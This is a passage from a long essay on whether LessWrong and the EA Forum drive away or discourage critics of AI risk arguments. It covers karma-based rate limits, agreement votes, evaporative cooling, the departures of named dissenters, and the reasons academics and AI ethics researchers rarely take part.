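Raemon also acknowledged a flaw in the requirement for several downvoters. Anyone who writes a lot will collect a few downvoters, even if most readers like their work. One more strong downvote, perhaps from an opponent in an argument, can then trigger a limit. He told one member who had complained about this that "the system probably shouldn't be rate limiting you". Another member had to wait a week to comment after a single bad exchange, which a second moderator called quite bad. That member had used AI to help write the comment that started the exchange, so AI risk was not obviously the cause.

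Moderators thought the limits affected very few people, but a rule can influence members who never trigger it. One member bitterly advised writing comments that nobody would vote on, because they push downvoted comments out of the 20-item window.

Friends can also help a member with a posting limit by upvoting them. One such member mentioned the limit privately to several others, and more than once someone responded by upvoting years of the member's old posts. Raemon warned that this might amount to voter fraud, though he didn't object to people upvoting recent comments they thought readers had treated unfairly. An outside critic is unlikely to know anyone on the site who would do either.

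### The experimental rule of 2024

By April 2024, LessWrong's moderators were also trying out a rule that relied on the judgement of experienced members. It flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that already had negative scores. Two moderators reviewed each case and limited about 60% of the members flagged.

One of the reviewers said he did not think the rule had an amazing track record. Habryka, the other, agreed but still found it useful for drawing his attention to possible problems. Members whom the two men limited saw no explanation when they tried to comment, but those limited automatically did. The published list from January 2025 does not include this rule, but moderators can still limit anyone at their discretion.

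Moderators cleared about 40% of the flagged members, which suggests that they did not simply ratify the votes. A moderator could decline to limit a sceptic whom experienced members had unfairly downvoted. But if those members had been too kind to an equally weak writer who shared their views, the rule would never have flagged that writer for review. Even a perfectly neutral moderator would therefore reduce the effect of biased votes without removing it.

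Habryka preferred limits to bans because people under a limit can still complain and, in most cases, answer comments on their own posts. He considered whether a member's comments improved the site's discussions, not whether the member was sincerely trying. He also admitted that the moderators had not given established members enough chance to argue against the new limits.

### Gerald Monroe's review

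The moderators limited Gerald Monroe, who had argued against pausing AI development. He thought they had punished him without warning or specific examples. They replied by quoting messages from April 2023 in which they had told him that most people did not seem to find his comments helpful enough. Monroe looked through the accounts of other limited members for a pattern.

Because he regarded the site's owners as firm believers in catastrophe, he expected views on AI to explain the limits, but they didn't. He described about 15 accounts and labelled at least four "doomer", his word for people who expect AI to cause a disaster. Others had written about religion, tried to align AI with ideas from the humanities, or run experiments. In several cases, one heavily downvoted comment seemed to him to be the cause. He blamed a member's views on AI for a limit in only one case, although he still thought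 some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI.

His result counts against the idea that LessWrong limited only people who doubted AI risk. He had a personal grievance and would have benefited from finding bias, which makes his contrary result more credible. But the list cannot show whether doubters were more likely than believers to face a limit.

To compare how often each group is limited, Monroe would have needed to know how many members of each had not been limited. Suppose a list of limited members contains four believers and four sceptics. If the site has 900 active believers and 100 active sceptics, then 4% of the sceptics face a limit and fewer than 0.5% of the believers do. If it has 500 of each, both rates are 0.8%.

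As with rejection rates, even the correct figures would not show whether the sceptics wrote worse comments or just joined more heated threads. Monroe looked at average karma, but the averages come from the same votes that might have been biased, so they could not answer the question. He also left out several members with negative total karma because he thought the reason for their limits was obvious. Outside critics could easily be in that group, since newcomers have so little karma that a few downvotes can take their total below zero.

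### Agreement votes on posts

Both forums try to separate quality from opinion by giving each comment two scores. A member can upvote a comment because they think more people should read it, and still mark it as wrong with a separate agreement vote. The agreement vote does not change the writer's karma or count towards a rate limit. Some members suspect that it has an indirect effect, because readers may be quicker to downvote a comment when they see that many people disagree with it.

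LessWrong doesn't have agreement votes on posts. In a November 2025 thread where members also discussed critics who had cut back, one commenter argued that people were predictably downvoting posts they disagreed with, and asked the site's team to try a separate agreement vote. A team member replied that this would probably work badly, because a short comment usually makes one main claim but a long post may make ten, and readers can't use a single vote to show which of them they reject. The team member thought even agreement votes on comments risked reducing a complex argument to one true-or-false statement.

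Another commenter answered that readers already reduce posts to approval or disapproval when they vote on karma. An agreement score on a post might mean very little, but it would give readers a harmless way to express disapproval. The commenter thought this would be worth it if it helped keep people with minority opinions from falling into negative karma and leaving. This seems the better argument where rate limits are concerned, because only the karma score can stop a writer from replying.

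A third person in the thread correctly said that the EA Forum has agreement votes on posts. When the forum's staff asked for feedback on planned reactions in 2023, a commenter under *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions* argued that people can sensibly disagree with a whole post if they reject its conclusion. The staff later extended reactions from comments to posts, including anonymous votes for agreement and disagreement.

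Readers may still downvote posts they disagree with, even when they have a disagree button. After someone posted a link to a *Wired* article in which a Stanford professor criticised effective altruism, one member noted that the post's score was low given how much discussion it had started, and recommended the disagree button to readers who found the article unconvincing. Others thought the article did not deserve a place on the front page, which is a legitimate reason for a downvote. Comparing scores from before and after the EA Forum added agreement votes to posts could show whether these votes protect dissent, but nobody appears to have done this.

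### What statistics exist

Nobody seems to have published a statistical study of how critical posts score on either forum. The closest work addresses other questions. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* used 189 posts that appeared on both sites between March and September 2025 to estimate a post's LessWrong score from its EA Forum score and topic. It put 134 of the posts into three categories of AI safety writing, but a defence of AI risk arguments and an attack on them could fall into the same category. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* measured how controversial EA Forum posts were by comparing their downvotes with their upvotes. That could show which posts divided readers, but not whether those posts were critical.

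Research on Reddit offers a rough comparison. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) examined four political communities. In each, it compared people who also took part in opposing communities with similar people who did not. Those who did got lower scores for their comments. The difference was very small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but statistically significant in three of the four communities. Political communities on Reddit differ from a forum that asks for careful reasoning, and people who take part in an opposing community do not necessarily argue for its views. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any penalty for dissent is large.

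A direct study of LessWrong or the EA Forum would be fairly easy, because both make data on posts public. Researchers could compare karma with the same kind of blind quality ratings that would test LessWrong's rejections. A correlation between low agreement and low karma would not be enough to show that readers downvote comments because they disagree with them. Readers tend to both agree with and upvote good arguments, so the two scores would move together anyway.

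## Why dissenting members post less or leave

A member with good karma, no posting limit and no quarrel with a moderator may still decide that posting isn't worth the trouble. If people who dispute AI risk arguments decide this more often than people who accept them, opinion on the forum shifts even though nobody has been excluded. LessWrong members call this evaporative cooling and have had a theory of it since 2007.

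### How evaporative cooling works

Yudkowsky (2007) suggested in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* that a group could become more fanatical even if no member did, because the least convinced members would leave first. He was trying to explain why some cults believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, survived their prediction that Armageddon would come in 1975. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. People who had given away their property could not bear to admit a mistake, so they found new reasons to believe.

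He took the name from a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms. They hold the atoms behind an energy barrier slightly too high for the average atom to cross. Occasionally a collision gives one atom enough energy to escape, and because it carries away more energy than average, the remaining atoms are cooler. In the analogy, the escaping atoms are the sceptics, who had restrained the rest of the group. Once they leave, the remaining arguments are between fanatics and slightly milder fanatics, and the group's idea of a moderate position becomes more extreme.

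Suppose ten forum members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The average is 45.5%. If the two lowest leave, it rises to 55%, though nobody has changed their mind. The member at 20%, who was about 25 points below the average, is now 35 points below it and is the most optimistic person left. If people are more likely to leave the further they are from the average, this member may well leave next, which would raise the average to 60%.

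The cooling occurs only if sceptics leave at a higher rate than believers and faster than new sceptics arrive. If the members at 5% and 90% leave together, the average barely moves, although the range of opinion narrows. The departure of a few critics is therefore weak evidence of cooling on its own.

Yudkowsky's essay describes a transhumanist mailing list he belonged to, which is its closest example to a forum. A small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list shifted to the left. Yudkowsky doubted that the group had planned this. The essay relies on a handful of such anecdotes, so it describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

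In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that groups should lean towards tolerating dissent and wait well past the point where ejecting a member first seems justified, since each ejection makes someone else the oddball. He thought even articulate troublemakers were useful, because a member with a mild objection looks reasonable beside someone who disagrees with everything. But he also thought a technical mailing list had to exclude kind people who lacked the background, or it would get no work done. An early commenter on the essay warned that a group without dissenters moves faster even if it is going in the wrong direction.

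### The exchange of November 2025

In November 2025, LessWrong members discussed whether this was happening to them. One wrote that more than one excellent critic of AI pessimism had cut back because contributing was "grueling / unrewarding", and that a spiral had already begun. The member thought readers set lower standards for arguments that AI will end in disaster than for arguments that it won't, and let prominent pessimists be ruder than others. The member also objected to how prominently the site featured pessimistic work, including the book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

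Someone involved in running the site conceded in a reply that "the default direction is towards evaporative cooling here", and thought the team should probably do something more deliberate about it. The team already favoured new authors and new perspectives when choosing posts to feature, but it did not do much else. The writer asked for the critics' names in a private message, partly to judge how large the loss was.

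Another moderator said they tried hard to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently, and thought most colleagues did too. They could not tell whether this went too far or not far enough, and invited examples of bias. They added that moderation is only a small part of what shapes a site's culture.

People who run a site have little reason to exaggerate its faults, so the concession deserves some weight. But the writer was describing a tendency they expected, and the request for names suggests the team had no list of critics who had withdrawn. Nobody in the public thread named any such critics either, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or ask why they cut back.

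The member who had complained agreed that the team tried hard and did better than most teams would, but thought the problem was that LessWrong had become the obvious meeting place for people who expect AI to end in disaster. If so, lenient moderation can help only a little, because it doesn't change who votes and replies.

### The work of being outnumbered

A 2019 thread about what discouraged people from using LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helps clarify what "grueling" might mean. Rohin Shah was then an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so he was not an outside critic, but he did not share many of the audience's assumptions.

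Shah first called those assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint", then switched to "viewpoint X" because he had not defined it precisely. People who held it focused on extremely superintelligent systems and described them by utility functions, which score each outcome by how much the system prefers it. They wanted every idea to connect by logical steps to a complete solution. They also valued exactness over methods that still work when something goes slightly wrong. Shah found some of this reasonable in moderation.

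He saw viewpoint X in the votes, the posts and the comments. He had written a three-chapter series, with the first two chapters meant to help people with viewpoint X understand the third, which contained the view he really wanted to get across. Readers upvoted the third chapter less. He classified all of the last 20 or so Alignment Forum posts, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X, and he could not really remember any comments from outside it.

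Written replies also took Shah a long time. He and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, once moved a discussion from the comments to private messages, and Shah estimated that they reached the same understanding about five times faster. In private, each could state a claim without justifying it and explain only the points on which they differed. Shah did not expect critical comments from viewpoint X to be much use to him, but he felt obliged to answer them. When another member advised him to stop feeling obliged, he replied that this was hard in practice.

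Being outnumbered can by itself create more work for a dissenting writer. If ten readers each spend 15 minutes replying to a post and eight of them disagree with it, the writer needs two hours to give each objection as much time as the objector did. If only two disagree, the writer needs half an hour. The dissenting writer therefore has four times as much to do, even if all ten readers are polite and intelligent.

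Shah said that the shortage of people close to his own view strongly discouraged him from taking part, but that none of the features of viewpoint X did. He could find such people at work instead. A dissenter could drift away for this reason even if nobody on the forum was hostile. Each departure also strengthens the reason to leave, because fewer dissenters remain to share the work of replying. However, Shah planned to keep posting, and his description of the Alignment Forum is now seven years old.

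### When the subject changes

Some members leave because a forum has shifted to something that interests them less. JWS, who had written nearly 380 comments on the EA Forum and a series arguing against the overwhelming importance of AI safety, announced a break from posting for the foreseeable future. But JWS said the decision had less to do with the forum than with wanting to move away from effective altruism as a whole.

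Most of the reasons JWS gave were philosophical or personal. JWS is a virtue ethicist, someone who judges actions mainly by the character they express, and rejected the movement's emphasis on maximising good outcomes. JWS no longer knew what effective altruism meant, had few friends in it, and had got little happiness from it in the previous six months. Only the last reason had much to do with how people responded to criticism. JWS was often unhappy to see criticisms of effective altruism go unanswered, but did not complain about moderators or hostile votes. The case fits evaporative cooling in that the forum lost a dissenter, but poor treatment explains little of the departure.

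Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that human-level AI is near, was much angrier about effective altruism's turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, in April 2025, Bouchard described once feeling strongly about the movement and later losing heart, and listed the turn to AGI as the first reason. Bouchard missed the movement of about 2015, when global poverty came first, animal welfare second, and AGI was at the margins.

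The list also included complaints about LessWrong's influence on the EA Forum, the jargon, members' reactions to reports of sexual harassment and racism, and how arguments about AI spread. Bouchard thought an inventive blog post from inside the community could become conventional wisdom without the years of testing an academic idea would face.

Readers upvoted this note to a score of 41. In reply, one person questioned whether effective altruists were doing less about poverty and animals than before. Another thought the turn to AI was justified but hoped Bouchard would stay.

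A change of subject can lead sceptics to leave a forum even when everyone behaves well and nobody drives them off. People who think AI may soon kill everyone have a strong reason to write about it, and the more they write, the less the forum offers members who think they are wrong. Those members can stay to argue about a subject they consider overrated, or they can go where people discuss what they care about.

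### Tone and standards of argument

Alex Turner, who now works at Google DeepMind, had about 120 posts on LessWrong when he built his own website and republished all of them there. He announced that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of the rationalist community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He put off explaining most of these criticisms.

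One of Turner's objections was to loose analogies in AI risk arguments. A well-known example compares evolution with the training of an AI. Evolution favoured people who spread their genes, yet people want many other things, so perhaps a trained AI will also acquire goals its developers never intended. Turner asks what the two processes have in common that would make the comparison informative. He offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy without such an explanation in a recent post on his own site. He is an inside dissenter, since he still works on alignment but disputes an argument that many LessWrong members rely on.

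Turner had another grievance, unrelated to AI risk. After he criticised a prominent researcher's treatment of other people, he complained that LessWrong readers expect victims to stay calm while describing what happened to them. He also thought junior researchers might keep quiet for fear that speaking up would displease moderators, who would hold it against their future work on the Alignment Forum. He did not claim that moderators had done this. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the site much any more, but he was still commenting there in 2026.

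Bouchard complained that members of the EA Forum had made insults and accusations of bad faith, and that some had used the "made me laugh" reaction to mock comments they disliked. Bouchard described staying polite and reporting the behaviour, but seeing nothing happen. Bouchard had also pointed out errors in a survey and received a brusque answer and many downvotes. The errors were later corrected, but Bouchard said nobody acknowledged who had found them. If this account is accurate, Bouchard had little reason to point out errors again, despite having been right.

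Toby Tremlett, who now runs the EA Forum, replied that mocking people with the laughing reaction breaks the forum's rules, and that moderators had sent the offender at least a private message in almost every case he knew of. Members who report abuse never see these messages, so they may conclude that moderators don't care even when the moderators are enforcing the rules.

### A critic with a posting limit

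Bouchard's withdrawal was only partly voluntary. In January 2026 the EA Forum's moderators limited Bouchard to two comments a week and warned that a full ban might follow. Staff chose this limit, unlike the automatic limits that depend on karma. Bouchard took it as an editorial judgement, believing that the moderators wanted a more collaborative forum with less debate and perhaps also objected to how Bouchard thought. Bouchard admitted to finding their explanation confusing and to guessing at part of it.

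Tremlett strongly disagreed with this account. He said the moderators had acted because of how Bouchard disagreed with people, citing sneering comments, overly literal readings and exhausting arguments that got nowhere. He recalled that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the forum in a week. He said many of those long comments contained misunderstandings that other members had to work hard to clear up, so a limit seemed better than a ban. He added that the forum needs critical voices and that Bouchard could be a valuable member in small doses.

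Bouchard denied intending to sneer and had asked for examples of bad comments but received none. Tremlett said he had tried to be specific but did not have time to write the long explanation the case might need.

Other members were divided. One, who disagreed with Bouchard about AI, thought the comments did not come close to deserving a ban and that the people Bouchard argued with were at least equally to blame for several bad arguments. Another thanked the moderators. This member often avoided potentially useful disagreements on the forum because answering such long comments would take too much of their limited free time.

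Shah and Tremlett describe similar burdens from opposite sides. A lone dissenter who answers every objection has to write a great deal, and the objectors may then feel swamped. Some of Bouchard's output may have come from being outnumbered, though the one-fifth figure is not enough to tell how much. A limit of two comments a week relieves everyone else, but a critic with eight objectors then needs a month to reply to them all. Whether this limit was fair depends on the quality of the comments, which nobody outside the dispute seems to have reviewed systematically.

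Tremlett conceded that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the limit to people waiting for replies. The EA Forum had once announced such decisions publicly, and he said he would discuss with the other moderators whether to do so again. He had been reluctant to announce them because, for small offences, a private message is less embarrassing.

### Who else leaves

People who accept AI risk arguments also leave or post less. In 2025, LessWrong member sunwillrise named 11 well-known authors who had left or now wrote less, in a running thread of short notes called *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024). One was included by mistake, because the author's farewell had been an April Fool's joke. The list included Turner and Quintin Pope, who has argued at length against Yudkowsky's pessimism. It also included Yudkowsky himself, who according to sunwillrise commented about once every three months.

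Gwern was also on the list. The reasons he gave were that he had his own website, more ideas than time to write them up, and less interest in arguing than when he started out. He said he would be suspicious of any prolific writer who posted as much on LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that any explanation should be compared with the null hypothesis that most people do not keep up a blog for ten years.

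A list of departed critics is weak evidence of a filter, because almost any list of people who were active a decade ago will include many who have stopped. Ordinary turnover can still change a forum's opinions if the newcomers differ from the people they replace. Ruby, another member of the LessWrong team, said staff had tried to preserve the site's range of topics, and that AI came to dominate because many people arrived for it or became interested in it. If most of those arrivals were already worried about AI, the average view could shift even if no sceptic left early.

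Some of those who leave have opposite complaints. One LessWrong member noticed that Turner and janus, a writer known for exploratory work with language models, had both recently stopped posting there directly, and that each objected to the sort of people the other represented. The member took this as evidence that LessWrong contained both camps. Someone suggested in reply that a forum is probably balanced if people at both ends are about equally unhappy with it. That inference is weak here because the two camps differ over how to study AI systems. A forum could be evenly divided between experimenters and theorists and still lose most of the people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

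JWS made a similar list for effective altruism from memory, while arguing that the movement was in decline. The list included rationalists who had moved away, among them Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, and several people on the political left. JWS connected the decline with the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. A scandal that large gave members a reason to leave whatever their opinions.

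Many authors also dislike the comments, whatever they think about AI. In one EA Forum thread, a member reported hearing from several core members of the movement that they hated posting on the forum and feared what people would say. The thread was about *Or, On The Willful Destruction Of Gardens Of Collaborative Inquiry*, an essay in which Duncan Sabien argues that people who constantly find fault and write little themselves drive away the people who do write. Sabien cites another LessWrong member, who recalled asking former authors what would make them write more and hearing that harsh comments were a huge drawback. The anonymous user who copied the essay to the EA Forum said they had been there for more than seven years, had over 2,500 karma, and had more or less stopped posting for the same reason.

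If Sabien is right, criticism is one reason people leave. Staff may lose some critics if they restrain the harsh ones, and may lose authors if they don't. Better manners would help both groups, but people disagree about what counts as rude, as Bouchard and Tremlett did.

Writing criticism can also be rewarding, at least for some insiders. A LessWrong member who often writes it said that even intense criticism of posts by certain well-known authors, including several AI safety researchers, usually taught the critic something and had a good chance of correcting the error. Those authors might respond differently to a critic they had never heard of, a comparison the member did not make.

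### The missing figures

Neither forum appears to have published a survey asking former members why they stopped posting. Most people who stop don't explain why in public, and someone angry enough to write a farewell may have different reasons from someone who lost interest.

Overall activity is a poor measure of whether dissenting members post less or leave, because totals don't show how many of the people posting were sceptics. JWS recalled that engagement on the EA Forum had been growing before the FTX collapse, spiked around the scandals and then declined, but gave no figures. LessWrong's post counts for November 2025 and February 2026 cover too few months to show a trend.

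Researchers could learn more from the public record by following individual members. They could take everyone who was active in 2023, have judges with different opinions on AI identify those who disputed AI risk arguments, and see who was still posting two years later. If dissenters had stopped at the same rate as everyone else, Pace's null hypothesis would be enough to explain their departures. If they had stopped at a higher rate, the researchers would need to ask them why, because posting records don't show whether someone left because their interests changed, they found a better job, or they got tired of the comment section.

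## Why academics and AI ethics researchers rarely arrive

Turner published about 120 posts on LessWrong before he moved to his own site. Most machine learning professors and AI ethics researchers have probably never posted there, so moderators haven't rejected them and voters haven't pushed their karma below zero. They are absent mostly because of how academics work and what some AI ethics researchers think of the AI safety movement.

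### What a forum post is worth to an academic

In early 2023 an academic philosopher asked LessWrong's members why most AI researchers didn't engage with the site. The philosopher's girlfriend had just returned from a major machine learning conference where more and more people expected human-level AI, perhaps within 10 to 20 years. Nobody there had mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky, even to disagree. When the philosopher asked researchers about the site, they generally said they couldn't see how Yudkowsky's approach would work in mathematics or code. Many thought the approach wasn't rigorous enough to disprove.

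The philosopher believed that these researchers were ignoring important warnings, but thought their habits made sense. Academics can't read every blog and work out what the author left unsaid, so they use journals to decide what deserves their time. Universities also reward journal and conference papers, so a professor who turns a good objection to an AI risk argument into a paper can count it towards a job or a promotion, which usually isn't true of a LessWrong post. Unless the post wins money in a criticism contest, the professor may get nothing for it except replies that take more time to answer. Preparation would take time too, and a LessWrong moderator suggested 20 hours of it to one newcomer.

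One reader blamed the form of the arguments. Academics mostly respond to work that supports a few limited claims with overwhelming evidence, the reader said, because critics can test each claim. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that took AI risk arguments to a wide audience, mostly draws distinctions between possibilities, which are hard to refute. The philosopher replied that people who wait for certainty about an urgent danger may miss it. That is a fair defence of speculative writing, but it doesn't give specialists anything more to test.

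Two other readers objected to the length of the philosopher's paragraphs, and one of them couldn't read the text as it stood.

### Stigma in universities

Academics may also risk embarrassment if they take the subject seriously enough to argue about it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews covered AI systems that could do AI research and an intelligence explosion, in which such systems build better successors faster and faster until the process no longer needs people.

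Researchers at the leading AI companies said that they discussed these scenarios regularly and that their employers encouraged it. Academics had often thought about them much less. A PhD student said anyone who raised them in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at one of the companies thought academics couldn't discuss them without endangering their funding, though this was an outsider's impression. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it.

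This stigma could keep critics off the forums as well as supporters, since a professor who publishes a long refutation of the intelligence explosion shows that they spent considerable time on it. But it probably gives supporters more reason to join, because those who can't discuss the idea at work may look for people online who will, while sceptics can easily find colleagues who agree with them. Stigma in universities might therefore lead more sympathetic academics than sceptical ones to LessWrong, although Field and colleagues did not study forums.

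The sample probably leans towards people who care about the subject, because someone who thinks self-improving AI is science fiction is less likely to give up an hour to talk about it. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. The stigma may also be weakening. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on self-improving AI for 2026.

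### Separate fields with separate venues

AI ethics researchers have two main conferences of their own, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both dating from 2018. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected all 1,770 papers that the two had published by July 2025. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and various individual researchers. The lack of such a conference helps explain why forums matter so much more to safety researchers than to ethics researchers. Safety researchers often discuss their newest work in preprints and on sites such as LessWrong, while ethics researchers can submit theirs to FAccT or AIES.

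Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then compared the titles and abstracts of the 3,550 papers. Subjects that appeared almost only in ethics papers included software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Those that appeared almost only in safety papers included outsiders tampering with an AI agent's reward signals and AI agents colluding with one another. Ethics researchers often involved in their studies the people a system would affect, but safety researchers almost never did.

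The two fields also shared several concerns, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their abstracts grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of this by making all scientific prose sound the same. But the shared concerns suggest that many ethics researchers could contribute to a discussion on LessWrong, and that researchers in each field risk rediscovering what those in the other already know.

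Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people handle the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps saying they would rather get on with technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, both sides attend the same event but talk past each other. They recommend the fourth, critical bridging, in which people set out where they disagree and work together on problems they share.

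A critic who never visits a forum may simply be disengaged. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, disengagement avoids conflict but lets caricatures survive on both sides, such as the idea that all safety researchers are strong longtermists (people who give overriding moral weight to the far future) or that AI ethics is only about biased algorithms. Disengagement is one of four ways of behaving in their scheme, but they did not count how many researchers behave in each way, so we can't tell from it how common disengagement is.

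A second study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by Roytburg and Miller, mapped which researchers had written papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords, followed by a language model, to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. The map left out anyone with only one paper.

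Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in this network joined two people from the same field. By their figures, the share would have been about 51% if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Co-author chains of up to five steps linked only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

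Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the two fields depends on a tiny elite is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, and would exist even if the fields weren't divided.

The 83.1% figure also obscures the 51% of researchers in the network whom Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. These numbers give an overall figure of 83.1% if the network contains only two groups, so the calculation seems either to omit the mixed researchers or to assign each of them to one side. Either way, about half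 the people who had published more than once had touched on both subjects, in a single paper or in separate ones.

Neither study measures who reads or posts on a forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts and acknowledge that they may have missed activity on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller looked only at conference papers, and they point out that people who never write papers together may still read each other's work. An ethics researcher could publish only with other ethics researchers and still read LessWrong daily. Still, the studies suggest that someone could have a full career in AI ethics without needing to read it.

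### Objections to the movement itself

Some AI ethics researchers have a stronger reason to stay away. In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper on the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They call these ideas TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The list includes the two communities that built the forums, rationalists and effective altruists.

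Gebru and Torres make two main arguments in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. First, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. In their view, researchers who promise to build "safe AGI" therefore skip the question of whether anyone should build it. Second, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in that pursuit.

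In introducing its paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now". Gebru also objects to how people talk about present systems. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". She was referring to the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

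The argument about testing ought to interest LessWrong's members, because it would support a ban on AGI and resembles the second premise of the AI risk argument, that nobody has a reliable way to give powerful systems the goals people intend. Gebru and Torres use the argument about history to explain why so many people treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and history is relevant to that. The argument cannot show that AI is safe, because a bad tradition can still produce a true prediction.

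Readers who accept their explanation have little reason to join a forum that belongs to one of the seven groups, since taking part might make the group look more respectable. The TESCREAL label can also give people a reason to distrust forum members before hearing them, which Nguyen warns about in echo chambers. Yampolskiy's categories of sceptic can lead forum members to distrust critics in the same way.

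Other researchers might dislike a forum's methods, whatever they think of its politics. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students who study the harms of AI, describe feeling like outsiders in computing, drawing on 16 hours of recorded conversation about their own experiences. For one class assignment, they had to remove unusual patients from a set of medical records before predicting insurance risk, and they realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. Later, established researchers warned them that colleagues might see them as just the "ethics person".

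They finally felt at ease in a reading group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education that met to discuss Gebru and Torres's paper. The conversation was slow, people from different disciplines explained their assumptions, and everyone was free to criticise the values behind a piece of work.

Raman and colleagues, who were writing about computing research rather than AI safety forums, treat personal experience as evidence and emotional reactions as possible signs of real harm. LessWrong's moderators look instead for predictions and numerical probabilities. A researcher who shares Raman and colleagues' approach might never get as far as disputing the chance of extinction.

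### Hostility in both directions

In a discussion of relations between the two fields, one EA Forum member wrote that they had often seen AI ethics researchers attack AI safety but had hardly ever seen the reverse, though they admitted that their sample was probably biased. Another member described one group of AI ethicists as philosophers seeking funding and influence, who "can't do fizzbuzz or know what a transformer is". (FizzBuzz is a beginner's programming exercise, and a transformer is the design behind most language models.) This commenter thought better of Gebru and her allies, who used harsher language but seemed to them more technically skilled and more interested in the truth.

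A third member, who expected downvotes for it, tried to explain the anger. As many AI ethics researchers see it, people in AI safety mixed with the big AI companies, helped to create general-purpose models and then distracted the public from the harm those models did. When the ethicists respond harshly, readers who don't know this history think the attack is unprovoked.

A researcher who has written papers with people from both fields tells colleagues in AI ethics that a few committed safety people will always consider work on bias and justice a waste of time, and tells safety people that a few ethicists will always be hostile to them. The researcher thinks everyone else can still cooperate, and that nobody needs to win over the extremes.

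Indifference may be a bigger problem on LessWrong than hostility. One member noticed that the forum generally disregarded research on bias and discrimination, and argued that this was a mistake because such research shows how models pick up unintended tendencies. Another replied that the public already worried about bias roughly as much as it should, and that the subject led into polarised politics. A third thought LessWrong had gone from sarcastic dismissal to great interest once researchers found models biased against white people. Some people do arrive from AI ethics, and one of them, trained in the humanities, found it sad that people worried about bias only when it affected them.

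It is unclear how often forum members insult AI ethicists directly. When a sceptic complained that people on the EA Forum often mocked AI ethicists, another member asked for examples and said that moderators had deleted their own harsh comment about a prominent AI ethicist because it might discourage future engagement. Someone else replied that moderators don't delete comments for such reasons. The member who made the claim declined to identify the comment, so other readers couldn't check.

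### Why sceptics don't bother

Many academics have no objection to effective altruism but find AI risk arguments implausible. A prolific sceptic on the EA Forum attributes the fact that such people rarely write about the subject to a "motivation gap", and explains it with an analogy to religion. Some Christians go door to door because they think souls are at stake, while atheists have no comparable reason to campaign. Someone who compared the polite, well-prepared believers at their door with the mostly crude jokes on atheist message boards might wrongly conclude that the believers had the better arguments.

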